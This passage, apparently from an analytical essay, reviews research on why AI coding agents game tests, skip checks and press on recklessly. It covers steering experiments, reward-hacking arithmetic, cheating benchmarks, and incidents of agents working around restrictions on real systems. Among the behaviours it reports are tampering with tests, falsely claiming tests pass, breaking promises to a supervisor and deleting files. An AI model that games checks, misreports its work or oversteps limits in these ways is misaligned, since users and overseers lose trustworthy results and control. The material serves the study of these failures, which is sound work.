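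To check what the direction measures, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues showed the models the output of a failing test, followed by a sentence giving the number of failures so far and the seconds the test had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures and levelled off at around ten. Raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect, so the rise was not just an effect of bigger numbers. The check did not include an approaching deadline, which is different from a slow test.

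### What happened before and after a hack

The clearest results come from Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with contradictory tests that no program can legitimately pass. The instructions forbid changing the tests, so the right response is to report that the task is impossible. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the agent changed or deleted a test, and called the first such change the hack.

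The researchers compared 48 runs that cheated with 48 that did not. In the ten turns before the hack, average task badness in the cheating runs rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the typical size of the activations, while over the matching turns in the other runs it rose by 0.2%. The two groups diverged about five turns before the hack. Afterwards, task badness in the cheating runs peaked at 6.5% and fell to 0.8% by the final turns, close to its level on solvable tasks. In the runs that kept failing honestly, it was still 5.6% at the end.

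A record of failures alone could produce much of this pattern, because failures accumulate before a hack and stop once the altered tests pass. Such a record would less easily explain why cheating and honest runs diverged, unless the cheating runs had failed more often by then.

The level of task badness was a poor predictor of cheating. Of the runs that never cheated, 73% at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run was a better predictor. In a random pair of one cheating and one honest run, the cheating run had the larger rise 77% of the time. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore describe task badness as a pressure that makes cheating more likely, with no threshold that triggers it. They compare the runs to students whose exam is going badly, who start from different levels of distress and do not all cheat at the same point.

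### Steering the model away from "going badly"

To test whether task badness causes cheating, the researchers changed it directly. At one layer, they replaced the activations *h* with

*h* + *α* × *N* × *v*,

where *v* now has length 1, *N* is the typical size of the activations and *α* is the dose. A dose of −0.25 therefore subtracts task badness with a strength equal to a quarter of the activations' usual size. The table gives the results for a task on which the unsteered model cheated almost every time. Its last column covers only runs that did not cheat.

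| Dose *α* | Runs that cheated | Replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | |
| −0.125 | 83% | |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

On a second task, the unsteered model cheated in 41% of runs. Adding the direction raised this to 75% at a dose of +0.125 and 87% at +0.25.

At −0.25 the model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, and its scores on general ability tests barely changed, but it was more persistent. Runs that did not cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit, and runs that did cheat did so later, at a median of turn 62 instead of turn 45. At +0.25 the model noticed the contradiction just as often but gave up on honest fixes sooner. This is the best evidence that task badness acts partly like pressure, since the model's understanding of the problem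 stayed much the same while its willingness to break the rule changed. Although the model cheated less at −0.25, its honest runs still wasted effort on hopeless fixes when they could have simply reported the problem.

The zero in the last row of the table is much less reassuring than it looks, because in 13 of 20 runs at a dose of −0.5, the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed, sometimes immediately after a message that it had failed. If it mistook failure for success, it had no reason to cheat. The user would then get a false report instead of a gamed check. The same model still solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 attempts, so an evaluation that used only solvable tasks would have missed the problem.

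Subtracting other directions also reduced cheating. At −0.25, it fell to 64% with desperation, 80% with a "task is impossible" direction, and 83% with nostalgia, which has no obvious connection to coding. A random direction left it unchanged. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model along any meaningful direction, but subtracting nostalgia lowered cheating by only 14 percentage points, compared with 58 for task badness.

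### Mood and task

The researchers also asked whether task badness was really an emotion. They built directions for 53 emotions and split task badness into two parts. The mood part is whatever a combination of the 53 emotion directions can reproduce, and the task part is the remainder. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. The mood part accounts for 34% of that total and the task part for 66%.

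The mood part is closest to directions such as "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated", and it points away from "calm" and "content". The task part resembles the direction for impossible tasks, but it is a remainder, so it may also contain unrelated material. Mood makes up a third of the direction even though the stories contained no emotional language. The model seems to associate failed repairs with distress even when nobody in the story shows any, presumably because the two so often appear together in human writing.

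When the researchers scaled each part to the same length and subtracted it at −0.25, subtracting the mood part cut cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the task part cut it only to 70%. The emotional associations therefore influenced cheating more than the information about the task did, at least at equal strength. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction only tracks the number of failures. In natural runs, the rise in the mood part before a hack distinguished cheating runs from honest ones only slightly better than the rise in the task part did (0.80 against 0.75, where 0.5 is chance).

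### How far the result extends

The main steering doses were 25% of the activations' size, roughly ten times the natural rise in task badness before a hack, which was about 2.3%. On the second task, a dose of 12.5% raised cheating by 34 percentage points. If the effect were proportional to the dose, a natural rise of 2.3% would add about 6 points. This is a rough guess, because the effect may not be proportional and the researchers steered at a single layer, which probably understates the natural effect. It suggests that task badness is one of several contributors to cheating.

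The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, task badness also rose with the number of failures, but it was high whenever the model was failing and did not distinguish runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly. The researchers gave the model solvable programming problems along with a forbidden function that returned the answer. Subtracting task badness cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. One of two random directions reduced cheating even further, to 1 run in 146, apparently because it made the model reason for longer and solve more problems honestly. Under the rule the researchers had registered in advance, the effect did not count as specific to task badness.

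Google's Gemma-4-31B behaved more like Qwen on ImpossibleBench. Task badness rose before hacks, though less distinctly. Adding it raised cheating from 42% to 56%, and subtracting it at the larger of two doses lowered cheating to 20%. Steering with a random direction made no significant difference. In a business task where the agent could open and copy a competitor's document, steering had no significant effect. The instructions did not clearly forbid opening the document, and the model gave no clear sign of regarding this as cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness matters mainly when a model knowingly breaks a rule, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

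They studied only one or two tasks per model and do not know why the three models differ. One possible reason they mention is that Qwen reasons at length between actions, while GPT-OSS mostly calls tools with little reasoning. If that is the reason, a state like this may have more influence on agents that write more about how their work is going.

### Other gauges of how things are going

Two other studies looked for a general sense of progress in language models. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models to find their way through a maze designed to have no good or bad associations apart from the reward. They extracted one direction from rewarded paths and another from punished paths, then tested both on unrelated tasks. The punishment direction made words about failure and impossibility more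 likely and aligned with negative emotions. Steering with it led models to describe themselves negatively, express uncertainty, refuse requests and backtrack excessively. The reward direction had roughly the opposite effects.

These effects also appeared in models that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning uses an existing representation of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, which they call functional welfare. They do not claim that the model experiences this welfare.

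In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) computed a direction in the activations of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to represent being on the right track. They used 300 invented conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player has worked out the rule, each new paragraph first satisfies the rule at some point in its text. The direction is the average difference between the model's activations after that point and those before it.

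On competition mathematics problems, activity along this value axis was higher when the model expressed confidence in its answer and dropped just before the model changed course. Steering towards high value made the model correct itself less often and write shorter code with fewer comments, while steering towards low value made it backtrack more and write longer, rambling comments.

This complicates the comparison with hurried people. The high-value model leaves out self-correction and acts as if everything is going well, while the low-value model does extra work. The high-value model's shortcuts are more like those of the saw operator who has made 1,500 safe cuts than those of an overloaded clerk. In the rule for when a check is worth making, confidence works like a low estimate of *p*, the chance that a check will catch an error. So for these models, a sense of failure may encourage gamed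 checks, while a sense of success may encourage skipped steps. This conclusion is tentative because it combines experiments on different models, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether agents skipped required checks.

Activity along the value axis can also rise for reasons unrelated to progress, so it doesn't reliably measure how well the work is going. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", and activity along the axis rose when the models used it. When instructed to use the preferred word in names in their code, these models wrote fewer comments, as if they had become more confident in the solution. People's confidence can also rise for irrelevant reasons.

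The directions may not all measure the same thing. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in their larger Qwen model and found that its similarity to task badness was zero, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The rebuilt axis also did not separate their going-well stories from their going-badly stories. However, it scored only 0.71 on its own test data, compared with over 0.95 in the original study, so it may have been a poor copy. Even so, nobody has shown that models contain a single general measure of pressure that explains all these results.

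### What this means for the second premise

There is strong evidence that models represent failure. All three models that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues studied had a direction whose activation rose as failures accumulated, and any agent that can debug a program must keep some record of what has already failed. There is good evidence that such a state works like pressure in Qwen, some evidence in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma, and little in GPT-OSS.

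None of these experiments gives direct evidence of whether a model feels anything. The researchers found task badness in passages about other people's pianos and backups, so activity along it cannot by itself show that the model is in trouble or that it minds. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about emotions in the full paper behind Anthropic's findings. Their emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a fictional character's. They found no sign of a lasting mood in the model's neural activity, though the model can still keep track of an emotional state by looking back at earlier tokens. Some philosophers would say that a state with the full causal role of a feeling is a feeling, but even on that view, raising the rate of cheating is only a small part of the role that distress plays in a person.

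The premise may therefore be literally true, but the Qwen results count against the objection if it means that agents' shortcuts must have nothing in common with those of people under pressure. People who just miss a target are especially likely to claim that they reached it, and Qwen became more likely to tamper with a test as its failures mounted. In both cases, a false success follows trouble reaching a goal, though the internal causes may be very different.

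Task badness rises with failure, whereas fatigue builds up with work even when nothing goes wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that models also have representations of fatigue and hunger, learned from human text. A model could use such a representation to write convincingly about an exhausted nurse without its own work getting any worse. Evidence of fatigue in an agent would have to show that it checked less carefully after a long series of easy, successful tasks than it had at the start.

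## Can reward for finishing the task explain shortcuts with no pressure at all?

An agent can learn a shortcut without anything like desperation or fatigue. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course rather than for finishing the race, and the agent learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets. It had never read any human text, so it could not have copied the habit from people, and the circling saved it no effort.

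Developers train language models partly in the same way. The question is how much of AI agents' behavior has the same explanation as the boat's.

### How a pass-or-fail score teaches gaming

Suppose a developer trains a model on a coding problem the model cannot yet solve, and a program scores each attempt by running some tests.

1. The model makes eight attempts. Seven are honest and fail, so each scores 0.
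2. In the remaining attempt, the model happens to write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. The tests pass, so this attempt scores 1.
3. The average score is 0.125. The gamed attempt is 0.875 above the average, and each honest attempt is 0.125 below it.
4. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely.
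5. On the next similar problem, the model is slightly more likely to game the tests, which gives training more gamed attempts to reinforce.

The process speeds itself up because, as gaming becomes more common, more groups contain a gamed attempt. If 1% of attempts game the tests, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one gamed attempt, and if 10% do, 57% of groups do. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer" and examines how the outcome depends on a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning starts. Two models with the same reward could end up with different habits because one happened to try a cheat early on.

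### When gaming pays

Let a pass score 1, and let stopping honestly and reporting the problem score *r*. Let a caught cheat cost *d*, so that it scores −*d*, and let *q* be the chance that a cheat goes uncaught. The expected score from gaming is *q* − (1 − *q*)*d*, which is higher than *r* when

*q* > (*r* + *d*) / (1 + *d*).

| Score for stopping honestly (*r*) | Cost of getting caught (*d*) | Gaming pays if *q* is above |
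|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.86 |

The first row shows an ordinary pass-or-fail score. An honest report that the task is impossible scores the same as a failed attempt to cheat, so cheating has the higher expected score if it has any chance of succeeding.

No term in this inequality stands for time, effort or tiredness, whereas the rule for when a check is worth making included *c*, the time or effort the check takes. Even if the model had unlimited time and cheating took more work than stopping, cheating would still earn more reward on average. The model doesn't have to calculate this, because training reinforces whatever scores better on average.

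The inequality assumes that the model can't do the task honestly. If an honest attempt passes with chance *s*, and the model stops honestly when it fails, honesty scores *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* on average. With *r* = 0.3, *d* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, gaming scores higher only if *q* is above 0.825, instead of 0.65. So gaming is most attractive on tasks where an honest attempt is likely to fail. A deadline could make gaming more attractive by lowering *s*, which would not require any strain.

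Raising *d* can train a model out of obvious cheats while reinforcing subtle ones. Suppose a model knows an obvious cheat with *q* = 0.4 and a subtle one with *q* = 0.9. With *d* = 1, the obvious cheat scores −0.2 on average and the subtle one 0.8, while stopping honestly scores 0.3. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) give this effect as a reason not to rely on penalties. They instead direct what the model learns from detected cheats into a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This also prevented cheating that the monitor had missed, though they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

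### What the arithmetic leaves out

The arithmetic explains why models game checks better than it explains why they skip steps. A pass-or-fail score rewards any check that makes a pass more likely, so it doesn't by itself train a model to leave out useful ones. A model might still fail to learn checks that don't affect its score. If the hidden tests never start the plugin, for example, a model would score the same whether or not it tried the plugin. Cuadron and Gupta found that running a project's full set of tests was not associated with fewer failures, which suggests that some ordinary checks also do little to raise the score. But if a check doesn't change the reward, the reward doesn't train the model to drop it. That takes some penalty for each extra step, such as a length penalty.

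Training can also reinforce habits that do nothing to increase reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates this with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. An action's hidden quality determines its chance of reward. A separate trait is more common among the better actions but has no effect on the reward. When training reinforces a good action, it also reinforces any trait that the action has. In a real model, a confident closing statement could be such a trait. If successful attempts tend to include one, training may teach the model to sound confident even when it has checked nothing, although no grader ever looked at the statement.

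### Does this happen in practice?

Experiments show that language models can learn to game a reward, but not that they always do. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes four games, each with a loophole that the instructions did not mention, which models often learned to exploit during training. For *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers at the non-profit group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking by reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one coding problem to another. When they instead trained models on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised the habit much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

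A cheat learned on one problem is useful only where the same loophole exists, so an agent that games unfamiliar checks needs something more general. One candidate is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. The boat agent was reward hacking but had no concept of reward. A model that leaves the tests alone only because it expects a grader to notice tampering is reward-seeking without hacking anything.

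The two kinds of good behaviour look the same until what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such a conflict in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For some copies, the documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For others, the documents said that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

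| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The task was the same in every condition, so neither workload nor time can explain why the late version's behaviour changed so much with its beliefs about the grader. The late version behaved much as the inequality would predict if the documents had changed *r*. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

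Later versions might simply absorb documents better. To test for this, Højmark and colleagues also taught the models invented preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set different authorities against each other. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Their choices between two other authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

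*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a small replication by one person taking a course, but it fits EleutherAI's experience. Reinforcement learning on automatic scores can make a model give more weight to the grader, but evidently does not always do so.

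### Why more varied training might make it worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore encourage reward-seeking even if it discourages cheats that work in only one environment.

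Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 problems from 10 environments, each with its own loophole. A trick that works in only one environment has about 1,000 opportunities to earn reward. If the problems instead come from 1,000 environments, each trick has only about 10 opportunities, which may be too few for the model to learn it. A habit of working out what the grader checks has 10,000 opportunities in both cases, so variety favors it over the narrower tricks. Variety also favors other general habits, including doing the task properly, but doing the task properly earns little reward on tasks that the model usually fails.

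*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, proposes a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough, and the rarer it is, the more varied training has to be.

The o3 results are consistent with this idea but do not test it, because they compare stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety. A proper test would keep the amount of computing and the loopholes the same and change only the number of environments.

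### Giving the agent a way to stop

If an agent cheats because stopping earns nothing, giving it a clear and acceptable way to stop should reduce cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this in *ImpossibleBench*, using the contradictory coding tasks that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues later used. They made the tasks by altering the tests of ordinary problems, for example by requiring the same input to give both 4 and 5.

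GPT-5 cheated on 54% of 349 realistic software tasks with contradictory tests, even though the instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. The agents could submit up to ten times, and the software kept returning them to the task after a failure. When the researchers let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that flagged the problem for a human, GPT-5's rate fell to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

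One explanation, in terms of the inequality, is that the flag effectively raised *r* by making stopping look like an acceptable result. But the flag also ended the run. Without it, an agent that had correctly spotted the contradiction still faced more rounds of failure and more opportunities to cheat. Across all models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised cheating from 33% to 38%. An internal state like the "task badness" found in Qwen could produce the same pattern, so this experiment does not separate the effect of reward from that of something that works like pressure.

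The effect of the instructions' wording is easier to interpret, because changing the wording changes neither the work nor the number of attempts. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% of the time under a strict instruction to stop and report flawed tests. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest version asked the model to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of these cases may reflect the conflict in the request rather than a tendency to cheat. On the larger software tasks, a looser instruction raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

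Two further results from Zhong and colleagues count against the idea that agents cheat to save work. First, agents cheated more on the altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, whereas an overloaded person would probably cheat more on the hard ones. The researchers suggest that cheating also requires some understanding of the code, so it is harder on hard tasks. Second, some cheats were elaborate. To make two contradictory tests both pass, o3 wrote comparison code whose answer changed after its first use, which was much more work than stopping to report the contradiction.

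### When the task looks possible

Impossible tests are unusual, and an agent might reasonably treat a broken test as something to fix. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore made success appear possible. It gave agents tasks in ten categories, from mathematics to board games, with a planted opportunity to cheat in most of them. The situation made clear that the agent should do its own work, for example because an interviewer would assess its writing, but the instructions usually did not forbid every form of cheating.

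In one task, an agent had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the agent's abilities, and a leftover log showed where a colleague had saved successful designs. After a checker rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at the colleague's work because that would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file in its next action.

Averaged over the ten categories, Grok 4.7 had the highest score (77.9%) and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest (11.2%). Nine categories are scored by how often the agent tried to cheat, and the tenth by how far its estimates shifted towards a user's views. The researchers also added a short reminder to the instructions for four agents.

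| Reminder | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 46% | 37% | 75% |
| "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" | 4% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| "Don't cheat!" | 3% | 13% | 17% | 59% |

The reminders didn't give the agents more time or make the work easier. If too little time or too much work had forced Astra to cheat, they could hardly have removed most of the cheating. Astra could evidently follow the rule when it was explicit. This fits a model that has learned to aim for whatever counts as success and treats the reminder as information about what counts. It also fits a model that follows explicit instructions better than implied ones, so it isn't direct evidence about rewards in training.

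The scores are a limited measure of everyday conduct because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents, and agents could not pass some of them honestly. The protein checker, for instance, accepted only the planted sequences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also looked for cheating in evaluations where it did not prompt models to cheat. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some cases.

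### Was there a deadline?

Two parts of CheatBench allow a rough comparison between tasks with and without a stated time limit. In one, agents must count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye and are told there is no time limit. Six of the nine agents cheated in every run, and the average cheating rate across all nine was 80%. The other part consists of two arithmetic interviews with "60 minutes on the clock", where the average cheating rate was 81%.

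This was not a controlled experiment. The jigsaw allowed only three checks, while the interviews allowed fifty. The harness also cut off the jigsaw runs after 30 or 60 minutes, though the instructions did not mention this. Phan and colleagues counted some fairly mild acts as cheating on the jigsaw, such as using code to enlarge the image. Still, agents do not need to be told of a deadline before they cheat.

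The same is true of carelessness. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Microsoft, Nvidia and the University of California, Riverside, tested agents that operate a desktop computer. Each of its 90 tasks had a hidden problem, such as missing information, harmful content in a file, or a goal that contradicted itself. In one task, the user asked the agent to run a script that would tidy a directory. There were two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. The instruction mentioned no deadline, and reading the script first would have been a small extra step.

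Across nine models, agents set out to pursue the goal regardless of such problems in 80.8% of tasks, and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. Asking agents to reflect before acting, or to consider safety and context, helped only partly.

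Shayegani and colleagues describe one of the failures as attending to how to do a task rather than whether to do it. Reward for finishing could produce this, since an agent that never gets credit for asking a question has no reason to learn to ask one. But the study compares already trained models, so it cannot show what caused the habit. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had similar rates on these tasks (84.4% and 85.5%), yet GPT-4.1 rarely cheated on the contradictory coding tests, while GPT-5 often did. Pressing on with a task and gaming a test may therefore have partly different causes.

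Agents have pressed on in the same way in real incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) discussed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

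We would expect training that rewards finishing a task, and gives nothing for stopping, to make agents reckless in pursuing it. But time pressure may also contribute, since agents in tests usually have some limit on steps, tokens or time. A finding of recklessness does not establish whether that limit played any part. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the cases with only the limit removed. Until then, the incidents are good evidence that agents press on past restrictions outside artificial tests, but only weak evidence of why they do so.

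### Why models differ so much

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each model cheated on the same 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios are the same, so the nearly eightyfold difference must come from the models or the software around them, not from the amount of work. Google made both Gemini models, so company policy alone cannot explain it. Training is the obvious candidate. It could change the terms of the inequality, because developers lower *q* when they find and fix loopholes and raise *r* when they reward honest reports of failure.

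But the spread does not show that reward is the cause, because models differ in many other ways, including their ability and the harness they run in. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks, partly because they found fewer of the planted opportunities. When the researchers moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general-purpose one, with the same weights and tasks, its cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. The same change made little difference on average for GPT-6 Astra.

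A model can also inherit habits from another model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate example answers, which often come from an older "teacher" model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced a Gemini model's confusion about dates and its tendency to blackmail in a contrived test largely to its teacher. Removing the suspect examples often did not remove the trait, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. Neither trait is a shortcut, but a habit of cheating could presumably spread in the same way. The model would then have a habit it did not learn from its own rewards, even if the teacher had learned it from reward.

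### Graders that reward thoroughness

The inequality doesn't imply that reinforcement learning must produce shortcuts. Developers choose what to reward, which can include checking, admitting failure or asking for help. According to Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, OpenAI researchers found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model on several broader tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models.

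Agents can also game rewards for good conduct. Phan and colleagues mention a training run that Anthropic rolled back after its agents had learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The disclaimers saved no work, and neither did the assurances of success that Qwen-AgentWorld added.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, met the same problem when they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour, a job that is almost entirely checking. They first scored each investigation on its own, by how concerning its findings were or by whether it identified a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, which was harder to game. They also had to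 include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With half of the training spent on such targets, the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%, and its audits became better than those of Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model.

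## Do limits on tokens and money act as time pressure?

Rewarding a model for passing a test gives it no reason to skip a check that helps it pass, unless the check has a downside. Most models have little sense of time, but every check uses tokens, which somebody pays for. Developers and users limit tokens with a length penalty in training, which lowers the score of long answers; an effort setting, which adjusts how much the model thinks before it answers; and a hard cap, which ends a run after a fixed number of steps, tokens or dollars.

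| Limit | Can the agent know of it? | Can the agent respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty in training | Often not, and it no longer applies once people use the agent | It doesn't have to, because training has already changed its habits |
| Effort setting | Yes, if the setting reaches it as text in the prompt | Yes, if training has taught it what the setting means |
| Hard cap during a run | Only if the harness tells it | Only if it finds out before it reaches the cap |

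### A price on every token

The simplest length penalty charges a fixed price, λ (lambda), for each token:

reward = success − λ × tokens,

where success is 1 or 0. Suppose a check uses 2,000 tokens and lifts the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.93. The check adds 0.03 to the average score and costs 2,000λ, so it pays only if

λ < 0.03 / 2,000 = 0.000015 per token.

If λ is 0.00001, the check incurs a penalty of 0.02 but still raises the average score by 0.01. Doubling λ to 0.00002 doubles the penalty to 0.04, so the check lowers the average score by 0.01.

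The rule *p* × *L* > *c* applies here too. The chance that the check catches an error and the model then fixes it is *p* = 0.03, the difference between passing and failing is *L* = 1, and the penalty for running the check is *c* = 2,000λ. The developer sets this penalty, much as a full waiting room determines how much is lost by spending ten minutes on a scan report.

The developer also sets *L*, and this formula counts every failure as 1, whether the agent misplaced a comma or deleted a folder. Suppose tokens cost $10 per million and a failure costs the user $10 in lost time. The check then costs 2 cents and saves 30 cents on average, so the user would want it. For this user, the price of a token is 0.000001 of the cost of a failure. A developer who sets λ at 0.00002 penalizes each token 20 times as heavily, and would train the model to skip a check that saves the user 15 times what it costs.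 The user also has to wait for the check, which narrows the gap between λ and the user's costs, but nothing in the formula makes the two match.

The model doesn't need access to λ, because training reinforces the attempts that score above average. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group succeed 43% of the time. Their scores then differ only because of length, so training reinforces the shorter ones, including any that are shorter because they left out a check. A check lengthens every attempt but helps in about three in a hundred. The saw operator faced the same imbalance, but training has the advantage of running through enough attempts to include the failures.

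An agent with this habit may skip the check even when the user has plenty of money and no deadline, just as the loan clerks still spent 48 minutes on each application after the extra work was gone.

### Cheap checks and cheap cheats

A per-token penalty explains why agents skip steps better than it explains why they game checks. Skipping a check always saves the tokens it would have used, but gaming a test saves tokens only compared with some alternatives. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem takes 20,000 tokens, a cheat takes 5,000, and stopping to report the problem takes 1,000. With λ at 0.00001, the penalties are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01. The penalty adds 0.15 to the cheat's advantage over the honest attempt but takes 0.04 off its advantage over the honest report. A successful cheat still scores far more than the report, and would do so without the penalty.

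A token price even discourages gaming that takes extra text, such as o3's elaborate comparison code and Qwen-AgentWorld's assurances of success.

False reports are an exception. Writing that the tests pass takes about a dozen tokens, while running them and reading the output might take 2,000. If the grader cannot tell a true claim from a false one, a penalty on tokens favors saying the tests pass without running them.

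### How developers train models to be brief

The Chinese developer Moonshot uses a budget instead of a price per token for its Kimi K3 model. According to Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the training for simple checkable tasks works as follows:

1. The developers estimate a token budget for each problem.
2. A correct answer within the budget scores 1, and a wrong one scores 0.
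3. Any answer that exceeds the budget scores −1, even if it is correct.
4. They first train a version with a generous budget, then lower the budget to train versions that make less effort.
5. They do this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, and combine the nine resulting models into one.

Under this scheme, a check carries no penalty while there is room for it, but it is very risky near the limit. If *x* is the chance that the same check pushes the answer over the budget, the expected score with the check is 0.93(1 − *x*) − *x*, which beats 0.90 only if *x* is below about 1.6%. A model that cannot estimate the limit precisely does best to stop well short of it. Such a limit resembles a deadline more than a price per token does, because the risk of a check depends on how much room is left. The rewards for agents' tasks are more complicated, so the 1.6% figure does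 not carry over to them directly.

Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, suggest that such penalties may have taught Kimi K3 to save tokens even when it has room to spare, which could be why it sometimes summarises its history early. They did not test this conjecture.

Moonshot had already run into a related problem with an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. Its developers reported that a model trained under a fixed token budget can keep producing short solutions even when the budget is lifted, so it no longer benefits from extra tokens. Their remedy, Toggle, alternates between training with a budget and training without one, and applies the budget to a problem only once the model solves it reliably. Raschka reports that Toggle cut token use by 25–30% with little change in benchmark scores.

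So training a model to be brief need not make it much less accurate, at least on benchmarks. But benchmark scores do not measure checking, so they would not show whether the model had stopped making checks that the benchmark tasks did not require.

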